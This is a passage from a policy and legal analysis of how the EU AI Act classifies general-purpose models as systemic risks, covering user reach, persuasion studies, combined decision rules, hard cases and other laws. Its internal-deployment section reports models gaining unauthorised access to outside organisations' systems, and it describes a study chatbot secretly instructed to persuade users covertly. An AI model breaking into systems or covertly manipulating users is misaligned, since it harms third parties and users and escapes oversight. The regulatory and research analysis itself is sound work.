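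Adding up figures for different services double-counts people, as in the app example. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives a combined total of 262.9 million users for ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, all three of which the Commission designated on the same day. Anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Reddit is counted twice, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 159.1 million to 262.9 million.

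### The missing figures for individual models

The largest published user counts are worldwide totals for companies or products. In September 2026, OpenAI referred to its "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users, and in October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

| What the figure covers | Area | Period | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's users collectively | World | Week | 1.2 billion |
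| Gemini app | World | Month | 1 billion |
| ChatGPT search | EU | Month | 185.6 million |
| Any single OpenAI or Google model | EU | Month | No public figure |

These numbers can't be compared directly. A weekly figure leaves out some of the people a monthly figure would count, such as those who use a product only once a month, so OpenAI's lead over Gemini is probably larger than the table suggests. Dividing the EU figure by the worldwide one wouldn't give the EU's share of ChatGPT users, because the EU figure covers only search. OpenAI says it calculated the EU figure solely to comply with the DSA and warns against relying on it for other purposes.

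The figure is still enough to conclude that at least one OpenAI model is almost certainly above any threshold in the low millions. Everyone who used ChatGPT search must have used at least one of the company's models. Even if these 185.6 million monthly users were spread across ten models, at least one model must have had more than 18 million. Some of these people may have sent only one query, which would not be enough to count as a user under the JRC proposal, but 18 million leaves a large margin.

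The missing figures matter more for models whose users are spread over many products. An open model might have five million users in the EU through several hundred apps, none of them large enough to have to publish a figure under the DSA, and neither its developer nor the Commission would know the total.

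## Whether wide use alone can make a model a systemic risk

An open model could have five million users in the EU but score far below the leading models on every benchmark. The Commission would need a legal basis to designate it as a systemic risk based on its number of users alone, and some reason to think that such wide use does serious harm. Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act provides that basis, and the evidence of harm is thinner than the JRC study on reach suggests.

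### The legal argument for reach

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a). The words "or an impact" would add nothing if every designated model needed high-impact capabilities, and courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that makes some of its words redundant. Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII link impact to users.

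The preamble is more explicit about reach. Under recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". *Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach".

Röttger and colleagues conclude from these passages that the Commission can consider reach, but they present it as one criterion among several and don't argue that it is enough by itself. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, also reads the criteria as covering both capability and reach. Palumbo says that the systemic-risk class exists because some models act as infrastructure for society, and that a model can have that role because of what it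 can do or because so many people and products depend on it.

### The legal argument against it

The main obstacle is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which only frontier models have, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or because of harm. Wide reach can therefore help meet the second requirement but not the first. Under this definition, a model with middling abilities can't pose a systemic risk however many people use it, so it would be odd to classify it as a model "with systemic risk".

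Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, regard high-impact capabilities as necessary for classification, although they think the law should be broader. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating a biological model trained with less compute than the threshold. It also assumes that a decision under Article 51(1)(b) must rest on high-impact capabilities. Both papers argue that the Act should cover more models, so a preference for narrow coverage does not explain their narrow reading.

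Recital 111 gives less support to the view that wide use alone is enough than the quoted words suggest, because the same sentence begins "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying", and the Court of Justice uses them to interpret an unclear article but not to override one. The question is still open, though, because Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII are as binding as the definition they conflict with.

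The Digital Services Act (DSA), by comparison, classifies services by their number of users, without any test of how advanced the services are. When the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen referred to "their large impact on our citizens and society", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Legislators could have written a similar rule for AI models, but in the AI Act they put user numbers at the end of a list of criteria that are mostly about capability.

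### What "specific to" could mean

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which lead to different results for a biased model that is widely used but not at the frontier.

| What must be specific to advanced models | Is the bias a systemic risk? |
|---|---|
| The kind of risk | No, because older models are biased too |
| The level of risk | No, unless bias is much more dangerous in advanced models |
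| Nothing, as long as advanced models also have the ability that causes the risk | Possibly, because all these models generate text |

Requiring a unique kind of risk would exclude almost everything, since even old models can give an attacker some help. The most permissive reading would make the definition nearly meaningless, because every language model can write text. Hacker and colleagues interpret the definition as referring to the level of risk, which fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. They would have preferred more open wording, but the Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as distinguishing the most advanced models.

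They still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This makes the number of users relevant again, but only for models at the frontier. If a middling model has more users than the best one, then by the same reasoning the danger would not be specific to advanced models. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, are even harder to fit into the definition, because better models usually produce fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which the hallucination rate was 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4.

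The Act also requires an impact on the EU *market*, which may be especially hard to show for changes in political opinion. Hacker and colleagues favour a broad reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the market's legal framework. Palumbo thinks the wording may make little practical difference, because the EU based both the AI Act and the DSA on its power to regulate the internal market. If a court read "market" in a purely economic sense, political bias might not count as a systemic risk even in a frontier model.

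On balance, a designation based only on user numbers would be easy to challenge, and the Commission could well lose. It would have a stronger case for designating a model that is slightly behind the leaders but has far more users than they do. Such a model might have as much overall impact as a leading one, and this reading would give the words "or an impact" a purpose without ignoring capabilities. To go further, the EU would have to amend the Act. Hacker and colleagues suggest defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and stating separately which models carry the extra duties.

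### What 10,000 business users prove

Under point (f) of Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption does not resolve the difficulties above, because the Commission still has to consider the other criteria and decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a).

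The compute threshold has a much more direct effect, because crossing it is enough to classify a model as a systemic risk unless the provider rebuts the presumption. Crossing it also requires the provider to notify the Commission, whereas reaching 10,000 business customers does not.

It is good that the presumption is limited, because the threshold of 10,000 businesses is low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about one in 3,000. A provider could presumably also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that most of the 10,000 had never used the model.

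*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises the Act for not explaining how to weigh the criteria against each other. The paper also gives a threshold of 1,000,000 registered end-users, but point (g) contains no number.

The comparison with Article 51(1)(a) is also a problem, because that point mentions only capabilities and sets no level of impact to compare a model's impact with. The Commission would presumably have to use the typical impact of a leading model as its standard, and nobody has established what that impact is.

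### Small biases in millions of conversations

Röttger and colleagues are concerned about a threat that arises from ordinary use, without any attacker. A chat assistant influences which information its users see and how that information is framed. One model might tend to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. Another might reinforce gender stereotypes in its stories, treat American customs as normal everywhere or give misleading answers about climate change. A single conversation makes little difference, but millions of them could gradually shift a society's beliefs, even if the model isn't at the frontier.

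Röttger and colleagues expect such harms to be less severe than the worst misuse of a frontier model, and write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they believe that, because so many people already use these models, the risks are "almost certainly materialising right now". They cite no experiment or survey for this. The claim is true only if the model leans consistently in one direction, the topic comes up, users change their minds, the changes last, and other influences don't cancel them out.

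The first of these steps has the most support. Hacker and colleagues review research on social bias in language models. They find that additional training with human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases, but that implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. These studies examine what models write, so they can't show whether that text changes what readers believe.

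### What the persuasion experiments found

The closest test of the whole process is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For the first four weeks, everyone had an ordinary chatbot, to get used to it and come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income. It did so whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, for example in a conversation about the economy.

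At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times the 0.034 produced by eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was statistically significant, so it was probably real, but it was very small.

This is evidence against the theory that slight biases have large effects. The covert chatbot was designed to change people's minds, unlike an accidentally biased model. The researchers also chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be relatively easy to change.

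However, the experiment has limits as a test of ordinary bias. It compared the covert chatbot with an unmodified one, which may have had its own biases, so it couldn't detect any effect that both chatbots shared. It also lasted only eight weeks, while people may use an assistant for years. And it covered one topic, but a biased model could influence its users on hundreds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found much larger effects, but it studied open persuasion. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their issues, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as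 effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came mainly from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. This may help explain why the covert chatbot achieved so little, since it had few chances to present a full argument without revealing that it was an AI.

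These results matter more for the capability criterion than for reach. They show what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade, an ability that a political campaign could use deliberately. This is relevant to harmful manipulation, one of the four main risks in the Code of Practice. The results are less relevant to a person who asks for help with a tax form, because nobody has told the model to persuade that person.

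The effect also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Two models with the same number of users could therefore have quite different effects on public opinion.

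There is only weak evidence that AI changes people's opinions outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finds no evidence of this elsewhere. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. But the lack of evidence counts more against large campaigns than against slow bias, because if a popular assistant moved everyone's opinion slightly over several years, researchers would struggle to find a comparable group that had not been exposed to it.

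### What can be multiplied up to a population

It is tempting to take an effect from an experiment and multiply it by the number of users. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, show why this can go wrong. They distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and a message can't persuade people who never receive it. In simple terms,

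average shift = share of people who receive the message × average shift among them

Suppose the model with five million users gives slanted answers about a particular tax. In one year, 4 percent of its users, or 200,000 people, ask about the tax, and the answers shift their opinions by two points on a 100-point scale. The average shift is only 0.08 points across all the model's users and less than 0.001 points across the EU's 450 million inhabitants.

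The result for open persuasion should be heavily discounted in this way, because few people have an openly persuasive conversation about basic income in everyday life. It also doesn't show how long the change lasts. The result for covert persuasion probably includes the discount already, since it compares everyone who had the covert chatbot with people who had the ordinary one, however often the subject came up. But it measures the effect of deliberate persuasion on one issue, so it can't simply be applied to the accidental biases of a commercial model.

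The total effect could be larger than the sum of the individual effects if people pass their new opinions on to others, or smaller if popular models lean in opposite directions. If the models all lean the same way, perhaps because their developers used similar training data, the combined effect might be considerable. But no single model would be responsible for much of it, so designating one would do little good.

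It is easier to estimate how many errors a widely used model makes than how many opinions it changes. If a model answers ten million health questions a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong, it gives 100,000 wrong answers a month. This can be calculated without knowing how persuasive the model is, although the number of people who act on those answers is still unknown. Similarly, a model that works less well for speakers of smaller languages gives them a worse service every time they use it. The claim that wide use is already causing harm is much more convincing for these cases than for changes in political belief.

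Image generation provides the clearest examples. Hacker and colleagues point to the large-scale production of sexualised images of real people without their consent, including by xAI's Grok on the social network X. Other image models far from the frontier have been used for the same purpose. A count of a model's users would leave out victims who never used it themselves.

### When many services depend on one model

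In the JRC threat model, small harms to individuals add up to a systemic risk. In finance, where the term "systemic risk" became established, it usually means "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", according to a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott that Hacker and colleagues quote. The 2008 crisis was so serious because failures spread from one institution to another.

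Something similar could happen if hundreds of services were built on one model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI tool to decide which emergency patients to see first, and each tool fails on 1 percent of days. If the tools run on unrelated models, one tool fails a day on average, and neighbouring hospitals can help. Ten or more would fail on the same day less than once in 10,000 years. If all 100 tools depend on the same model and fail whenever it does, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together on three or four days a year, when none of the hospitals can help the others.

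Both cases have the same number of users, so reach, as the JRC study defines it, is the same in both. To distinguish them, a regulator would need to know how many services depend on the model, whether they have a backup and how quickly they could switch to it. Counting business users under point (f) comes somewhat closer to measuring this dependence than counting individuals does, because each business may run a separate service.

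The risk also depends on what the services share. If they all send requests to the developer's servers, an outage there stops them all. Hospitals that run an open model on their own computers avoid a common outage, but their copies may all have the same hidden flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate a certain symptom, and the developer can't correct every copy at once. A closed model is easier to fix centrally, although a faulty update would reach everyone at once.

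Different models can also fail together. Hacker and colleagues describe how banks or investors whose models learned from similar data could all react the same way during a crisis and make it worse. Assessing each model's reach separately would miss this risk, because it comes from the similarity between the models.

### Hospitals and power grids

Röttger and colleagues also leave out the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and financial systems. They describe this as another way to understand reach, based on where and how people use a model. Recital 110 lists "disruptions of critical sectors" among the possible systemic risks, which supports including such use.

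The number of users can be a badly misleading measure of systemic risk. Suppose 40 electricity companies (the business users) and 3,000 engineers (the end-users) use the same model to balance supply and plan repairs. Both numbers are far below any proposed threshold for reach, but tens of millions of people depend on the electricity. By contrast, a model that writes birthday poems for five million people could disappear overnight without much consequence.

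Carey similarly argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk if companies built it into critical infrastructure, while a model trained with more might pose none. The Act has other rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which apply to certain uses in critical infrastructure and essential services. But those rules deal with each system separately, so an assessment of one electricity company's tool would not necessarily reveal that 39 others relied on the same model.

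Carey sees a more general gap in this division between models and systems, because the Act defines systemic risk for models, but the risk often arises from the systems that people build with them. The Commission could reduce the problem by adding a criterion to Annex XIII on how far critical services depend on a model. The number of sectors and large operators that rely on the model would be more informative than the number of people who use it directly. The legal difficulty would remain, because a model with ordinary capabilities would still have to fit the definition of systemic risk.

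### Whether the extra duties would help

Even if the Commission could designate a model as a systemic risk because it is widely used, the duties that follow might not address the harm. Legislators and the drafters of the Code of Practice had the dangers of frontier models in mind. Protecting a model's weights from theft and testing whether it can help make a biological weapon do not reduce gender stereotypes, for example. If the model is open, its weights are already public, so protecting them from theft is irrelevant.

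Röttger and colleagues accept that some of the duties have little to do with how widely a model is used, but reply that most are general enough to cover risks from wide use. For example, providers have to document a model's risks and what they do about them in a "Model Report", which could include tests for bias as well as for dangerous capabilities. They based this reply on the third draft of the Code, which treated discrimination and risks to democracy as secondary.

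The final Code, as Hacker and colleagues describe it, gives the reply some support. It requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they identify systemic risks, and it mentions discrimination and hallucinations. But the four systemic risks it specifies are the same as in the draft and do not include discrimination. The Code also repeats that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

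That requirement undermines the reply for a middling model. Article 55 obliges a provider to assess and mitigate *systemic* risks. If the model's bias is not a systemic risk under Article 3(65), the provider has no clear duty to reduce it, even if bias was the Commission's reason for designating the model. The provider could pay for security measures while the bias remained.

Supervising such duties would also be hard. The AI Office would need experts on social effects as well as on weapons and hacking, and would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer to a political question. Röttger and colleagues warn that an emphasis on bias could make the rules more contentious and distract from frontier dangers. They leave it to policymakers to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

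For the most popular services, the DSA is better suited to the task. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT's search function poses to elections, public debate, media pluralism and mental well-being, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will also face independent audits and that approved researchers will be able to request data from it. Those data could show how often the service gives slanted answers in practice, which the JRC study and the persuasion experiments cannot show.

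The DSA would not help with the open model from the start of this section if its five million users were spread over several hundred small apps, each far below the DSA's threshold. Designating the model under the AI Act would fill that gap, but the Commission's legal grounds for doing so would also be weakest here, because the model is so far from the frontier.

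## Using the criteria together: decision rules and hard cases

An open model with five million users and middling benchmark scores meets one criterion and fails the others. Many models will give mixed results, because compute, capability, safety results and reach measure different things. The Commission therefore needs a way to combine the criteria. It could classify a model as having systemic risk if the model meets any one criterion, or only if it meets all of them. It could also apply the criteria in stages, or weigh them together as Annex XIII provides.

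### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose a regulator has three tests whose errors are independent. Each flags 80 percent of the models that pose a systemic risk and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has a list of risky models to check a test against.

If one positive result is enough to flag a model, the regulator misses a risky model only when all three tests miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, so the regulator catches 99.2 percent of risky models. But the chance that a harmless model passes all three tests is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent, so the regulator wrongly flags 14.3 percent of harmless models. If all three results must be positive, the regulator catches only 51.2 percent of risky models but wrongly flags just one harmless model in 8,000.

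The last column of the table applies each rule to 20 risky models and 180 others.

| Rule | Risky models caught | Others wrongly flagged | Of 20 risky models and 180 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 5% | 16 caught, 9 wrongly flagged |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 20 caught, 26 wrongly flagged |
| At least two | 89.6% | 0.7% | 18 caught, 1 wrongly flagged |
| Staged screen | 76.8% | 0.5% | 15 caught, 1 wrongly flagged |
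| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 10 caught, 0 wrongly flagged |

When any one test is enough, more than half of the models in the class are there by mistake. Requiring two positive results is better on both counts than using a single test.

In the staged screen, every model takes the first test. Only the models that test positive take the other two, and the screen flags those that test positive on at least one of them. The regulator therefore runs 250 tests instead of 600. But the screen can never catch more risky models than its first test does, which is also the weakness of the two-tier proposal for safety testing. The regulator can reduce this problem by setting the first threshold low. If the first test were positive for 98 percent of risky models and 40 percent of the others, the whole screen would catch 94 percent of risky models and wrongly flag 4 percent of the others, using about 380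 tests.

The table has no row for an overall judgement because Annex XIII contains no formula. A regulator could still make such a judgement more consistent by working out how much each result should change its estimate of the chance that a model is risky. One in ten of the 200 models is risky, so the chance starts at 10 percent. It falls to about 7 percent after one positive result and two negative ones, and rises to about 86 percent after two positive results and one negative one. When the tests are equally good, a careful overall judgement therefore leads to the same decisions as requiring two positive results.

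An overall judgement is more useful when some tests are better than others. A very high score on a demanding hacking test may matter more than two unremarkable results, and a rule that only counts positive results can't allow for that. The drawback is that a provider can't work out in advance how the Commission will weigh the evidence.

### Correlated tests

Errors in real tests are correlated. Training compute predicts average benchmark performance, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities tend to rise with the general capability those benchmarks measure. If one of these measures underestimates a model, the others probably will too.

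If the three tests always gave the same result, every rule in the table would catch 80 percent of risky models and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, so the second and third tests would be a waste of money. Suppose instead that the tests all give the same result for half of the models and are independent for the rest. Flagging a model when at least one test is positive then catches 89.6 percent of risky models and wrongly flags 9.6 percent of the others. Requiring all three tests to be positive catches 65.6 percent and wrongly flags 2.5 percent.

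Reach and safeguards are less closely related to capability, so they add more new information. But this information helps identify risky models only if it is related to the risk. There is little evidence that wide use by itself causes serious harm, so a test based on reach might wrongly flag far more than 5 percent of harmless models.

The Act also limits how the Commission can combine the criteria. High-impact capabilities are enough by themselves under Article 51(1)(a), so the Commission can't require a model to meet every criterion. Designating a model for meeting any one criterion would also be risky, because a designation based only on the number of users would be easy to challenge. The AI Office can use a staged screen to decide which models to examine, but the screen wouldn't release a provider from its duty to notify.

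### Five hard cases

The cases below are hypothetical, although real incidents have made the fourth one urgent.

| Case | Training compute | Capability | Safety tests | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a frontier model | Usually below 10^25 FLOP | Near the frontier | Depends on the developer | Possibly wide |
| Older model with tens of millions of EU users | Above or below | Overtaken | Ordinary | Very wide |
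| Open mid-range model with weak safeguards | Below | Middling | Bad | Unknown |
| Frontier model used only by its developer | Above | Highest | Often few safeguards | No outside users |
| Powerful but narrow biology model | Varies | Very high in one field | Dangerous ability | Small |

The first four models would all qualify if any one criterion were enough, but none would if a model had to meet every criterion. The biology model is a separate problem, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models.

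#### The distilled model

Whether a distilled model crosses the compute threshold depends partly on where its training text came from. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must count the compute used to generate training text that isn't publicly accessible, including text it later threw away, but not the compute that trained the larger parent model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by a model that uses 500 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Writing the text takes about 5 × 10^24, so the total is 5.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. If the large model wrote three versions of every text and the developer kept the best, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the text were already public, only the 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the small model would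 count. The small model might be equally capable in all three cases.

Who did the distilling may also matter. The guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, which would not include a model distilled by a competitor. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models. It is less clear whether they also inherit systemic-risk status.

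Capability should decide this case, because a model that matches the most advanced ones meets the Act's definition however little compute was used to train it. But under the guidelines, a provider below the compute threshold has no duty to notify, so the AI Office would have to find the model itself. If it does, it has the power to act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission should be able to designate a qualifying model it didn't previously know about.

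#### The older model

The Act can treat two otherwise similar older models differently because of their training compute. If both have 30 million EU users and the same outdated abilities, but one took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other 8 × 10^24, only the first is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission could designate the second only by relying heavily on its reach.

A staged screen that began with capability would leave out both models without checking how many people use them. Leaving them out is defensible if most people use them for ordinary chat, especially if the Digital Services Act already covers the service, but harder to defend if hospitals or electricity companies depend on one of them. The AI Office should therefore ask what the 30 million people use the model for before giving that number much weight.

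#### The open model with weak safeguards

As with any open model, the safeguards score matters less than what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards. If the model then matches the leading models in one dangerous field, the Commission could argue that it has equivalent capabilities, although the Act doesn't specify whether one field is enough. If it doesn't match them in any dangerous field, the case for designation is weak.

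The rules on modified models do not help much here. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing refusals takes far less, so a person who published an unrestricted version would normally have none of a provider's duties. This is another reason to test the unrestricted version when classifying the original model.

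#### The model that never leaves the company

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them, and never release some. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these models may have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than public ones. Outsiders also have no user reports or independent tests to show what these models can do. But the developer knows how much compute it used for training, and its cloud supplier may be able to estimate the amount.

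In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

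These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders even if the public doesn't use it. A regulator that required wide reach would exclude such a model, however capable it was.

Whether the Act covers a model like this is disputed. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 refers only to placing general-purpose models on the market, while for AI systems it adds "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use in the EU.

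Pistillo (2025) sets out a way around this obstacle in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. To do useful work, a model normally must be part of a system with access to tools and data. Under recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A company that gave its staff in Dublin an agent built on an unreleased model could therefore be covered.

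The Act's research exemption covers only models and systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo considers it narrow because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the model is put into service or placed on the market. An agent that helps build a company's next commercial model would probably not qualify as purely scientific.

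The argument has weak points. It relies on a recital, which can't override an article. The same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could also argue that an agent used only by staff in California is not in use in the EU. Testing before a model is put into service is probably exempt too, and both incidents happened during tests.

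Andrš cautiously concludes that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. The Commission has a stronger case that the model is in scope if the provider plans to sell it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main training run, and providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks throughout that lifecycle. So a risk assessment could be inadequate even if the failure came to light before release.

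The Commission's inquiries may clarify some of this. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered them insufficient. The Office asked about external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

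Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The article cites Bloomberg as reporting that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

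#### The biology model

Suppose a model designs proteins better than any other but can't write a sentence. Even if it could help create a dangerous virus, the Commission couldn't apply any of the criteria for systemic risk unless the model counted as general-purpose.

The guidelines give similar examples from harmless fields. A model trained only to predict the weather or simulate physical systems falls outside the rules, even at 10^24 FLOP.

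The provider of a biology model could make the same argument. The Commission could reply that the model, exceptionally, performs a wide range of distinct tasks, such as predicting structures, designing enzymes and explaining mutations. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, so the legislators seem to have expected some models that work with such sequences to qualify. But if the model is narrow, no combination of the criteria can bring it into the class. The EU would have to change the Act or regulate such models under another law.

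### What mistakes cost

Vanschoren warns that classifying too many models could stifle innovation and burden smaller developers disproportionately, while classifying too few could leave serious dangers unaddressed. The earlier example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Accepting any one positive result, rather than requiring two, catches about two more risky models out of 20 but wrongly flags about 24 more of the others. It is the better rule only if missing a risky model does more than about 13 times as much harm as wrongly classifying a harmless one.

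The ratio is surely much higher than 13 for a model that could help to start an epidemic, but it may be below 13 for one whose worst likely effect is a slight political bias. A regulator therefore has good reason to act on a single strong warning about weapons or hacking, but to ask for more evidence before classifying a model because it has many users.

The Commission can also correct a mistaken designation more easily than a missed one. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months, although it will have borne the costs in the meantime. If the Commission overlooks a dangerous open model, it can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

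A broad rule would hurt small developers most, because they would lose the protection that the compute threshold gives them. If a university or start-up released a cheap open model, a bad safety score or a sudden rise in users could put the model in the systemic-risk class. Even developers whose models never entered that class might have to pay for tests and legal advice to find out whether the rule applied to them, since the designation criteria are vague.

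A broad rule would also strain the regulator. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If accepting any positive result put 46 models in the class, the Office would have fewer than one of these 40 people per model. If the rule required two positive results, 19 models would qualify and the Office would have about two people for each. Wrongly classified models would therefore leave staff with less time for dangerous ones.

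A two-stage process would reduce both missed risky models and wrong classifications. Meeting any one of the three tests could trigger a closer examination, and a model could be classified only after that examination. If the examination confirmed 95 percent of the risky models it received and 5 percent of the others, the whole process would catch 94 percent of risky models and wrongly classify 0.7 percent of the rest. The AI Office would examine 46 models instead of 200. The scientific panel's alerts already work in much the same way.

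### What other laws use

Other laws on advanced AI mostly avoid these problems by using simpler criteria. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As signed, it defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The revenue test includes affiliated companies. Frontier model developers with less revenue still have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also ties its safety duties to training compute, and its decree set the threshold at 10^26.

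| Law | Training compute | Company revenue | Benchmarks or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 | Not a criterion | Can count |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for heavier duties | Not criteria |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for heavier duties | Not criteria |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Not the basis for safety duties | Not the main test |

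Illinois will follow with a law, SB 315, in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's law defines danger in absolute terms. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of contributing, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is much more concrete than the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. But the law uses compute and revenue, not this definition, to decide which developers it covers. The definition determines which risks those developers must deal with.

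Of the five hard cases, New York's law would clearly cover only the frontier model that its developer uses internally, provided its training took more than 10^26 operations. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws explicitly address internal use but leave terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed US federal law would have allowed enforcement only after a model's release. So the states handle this case more clearly than the EU, but their criteria would miss a capable distilled model trained below the threshold.

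Legislators have practical reasons to prefer compute and revenue, which are easy to check and don't depend on how well someone ran a test. If a law specified a particular benchmark score, models might saturate that benchmark before the law took effect.

A revenue threshold also protects small companies and roughly identifies those that can afford to comply, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up could train one of the world's best models before it had many customers, and would then escape the heavier duties in California and New York.

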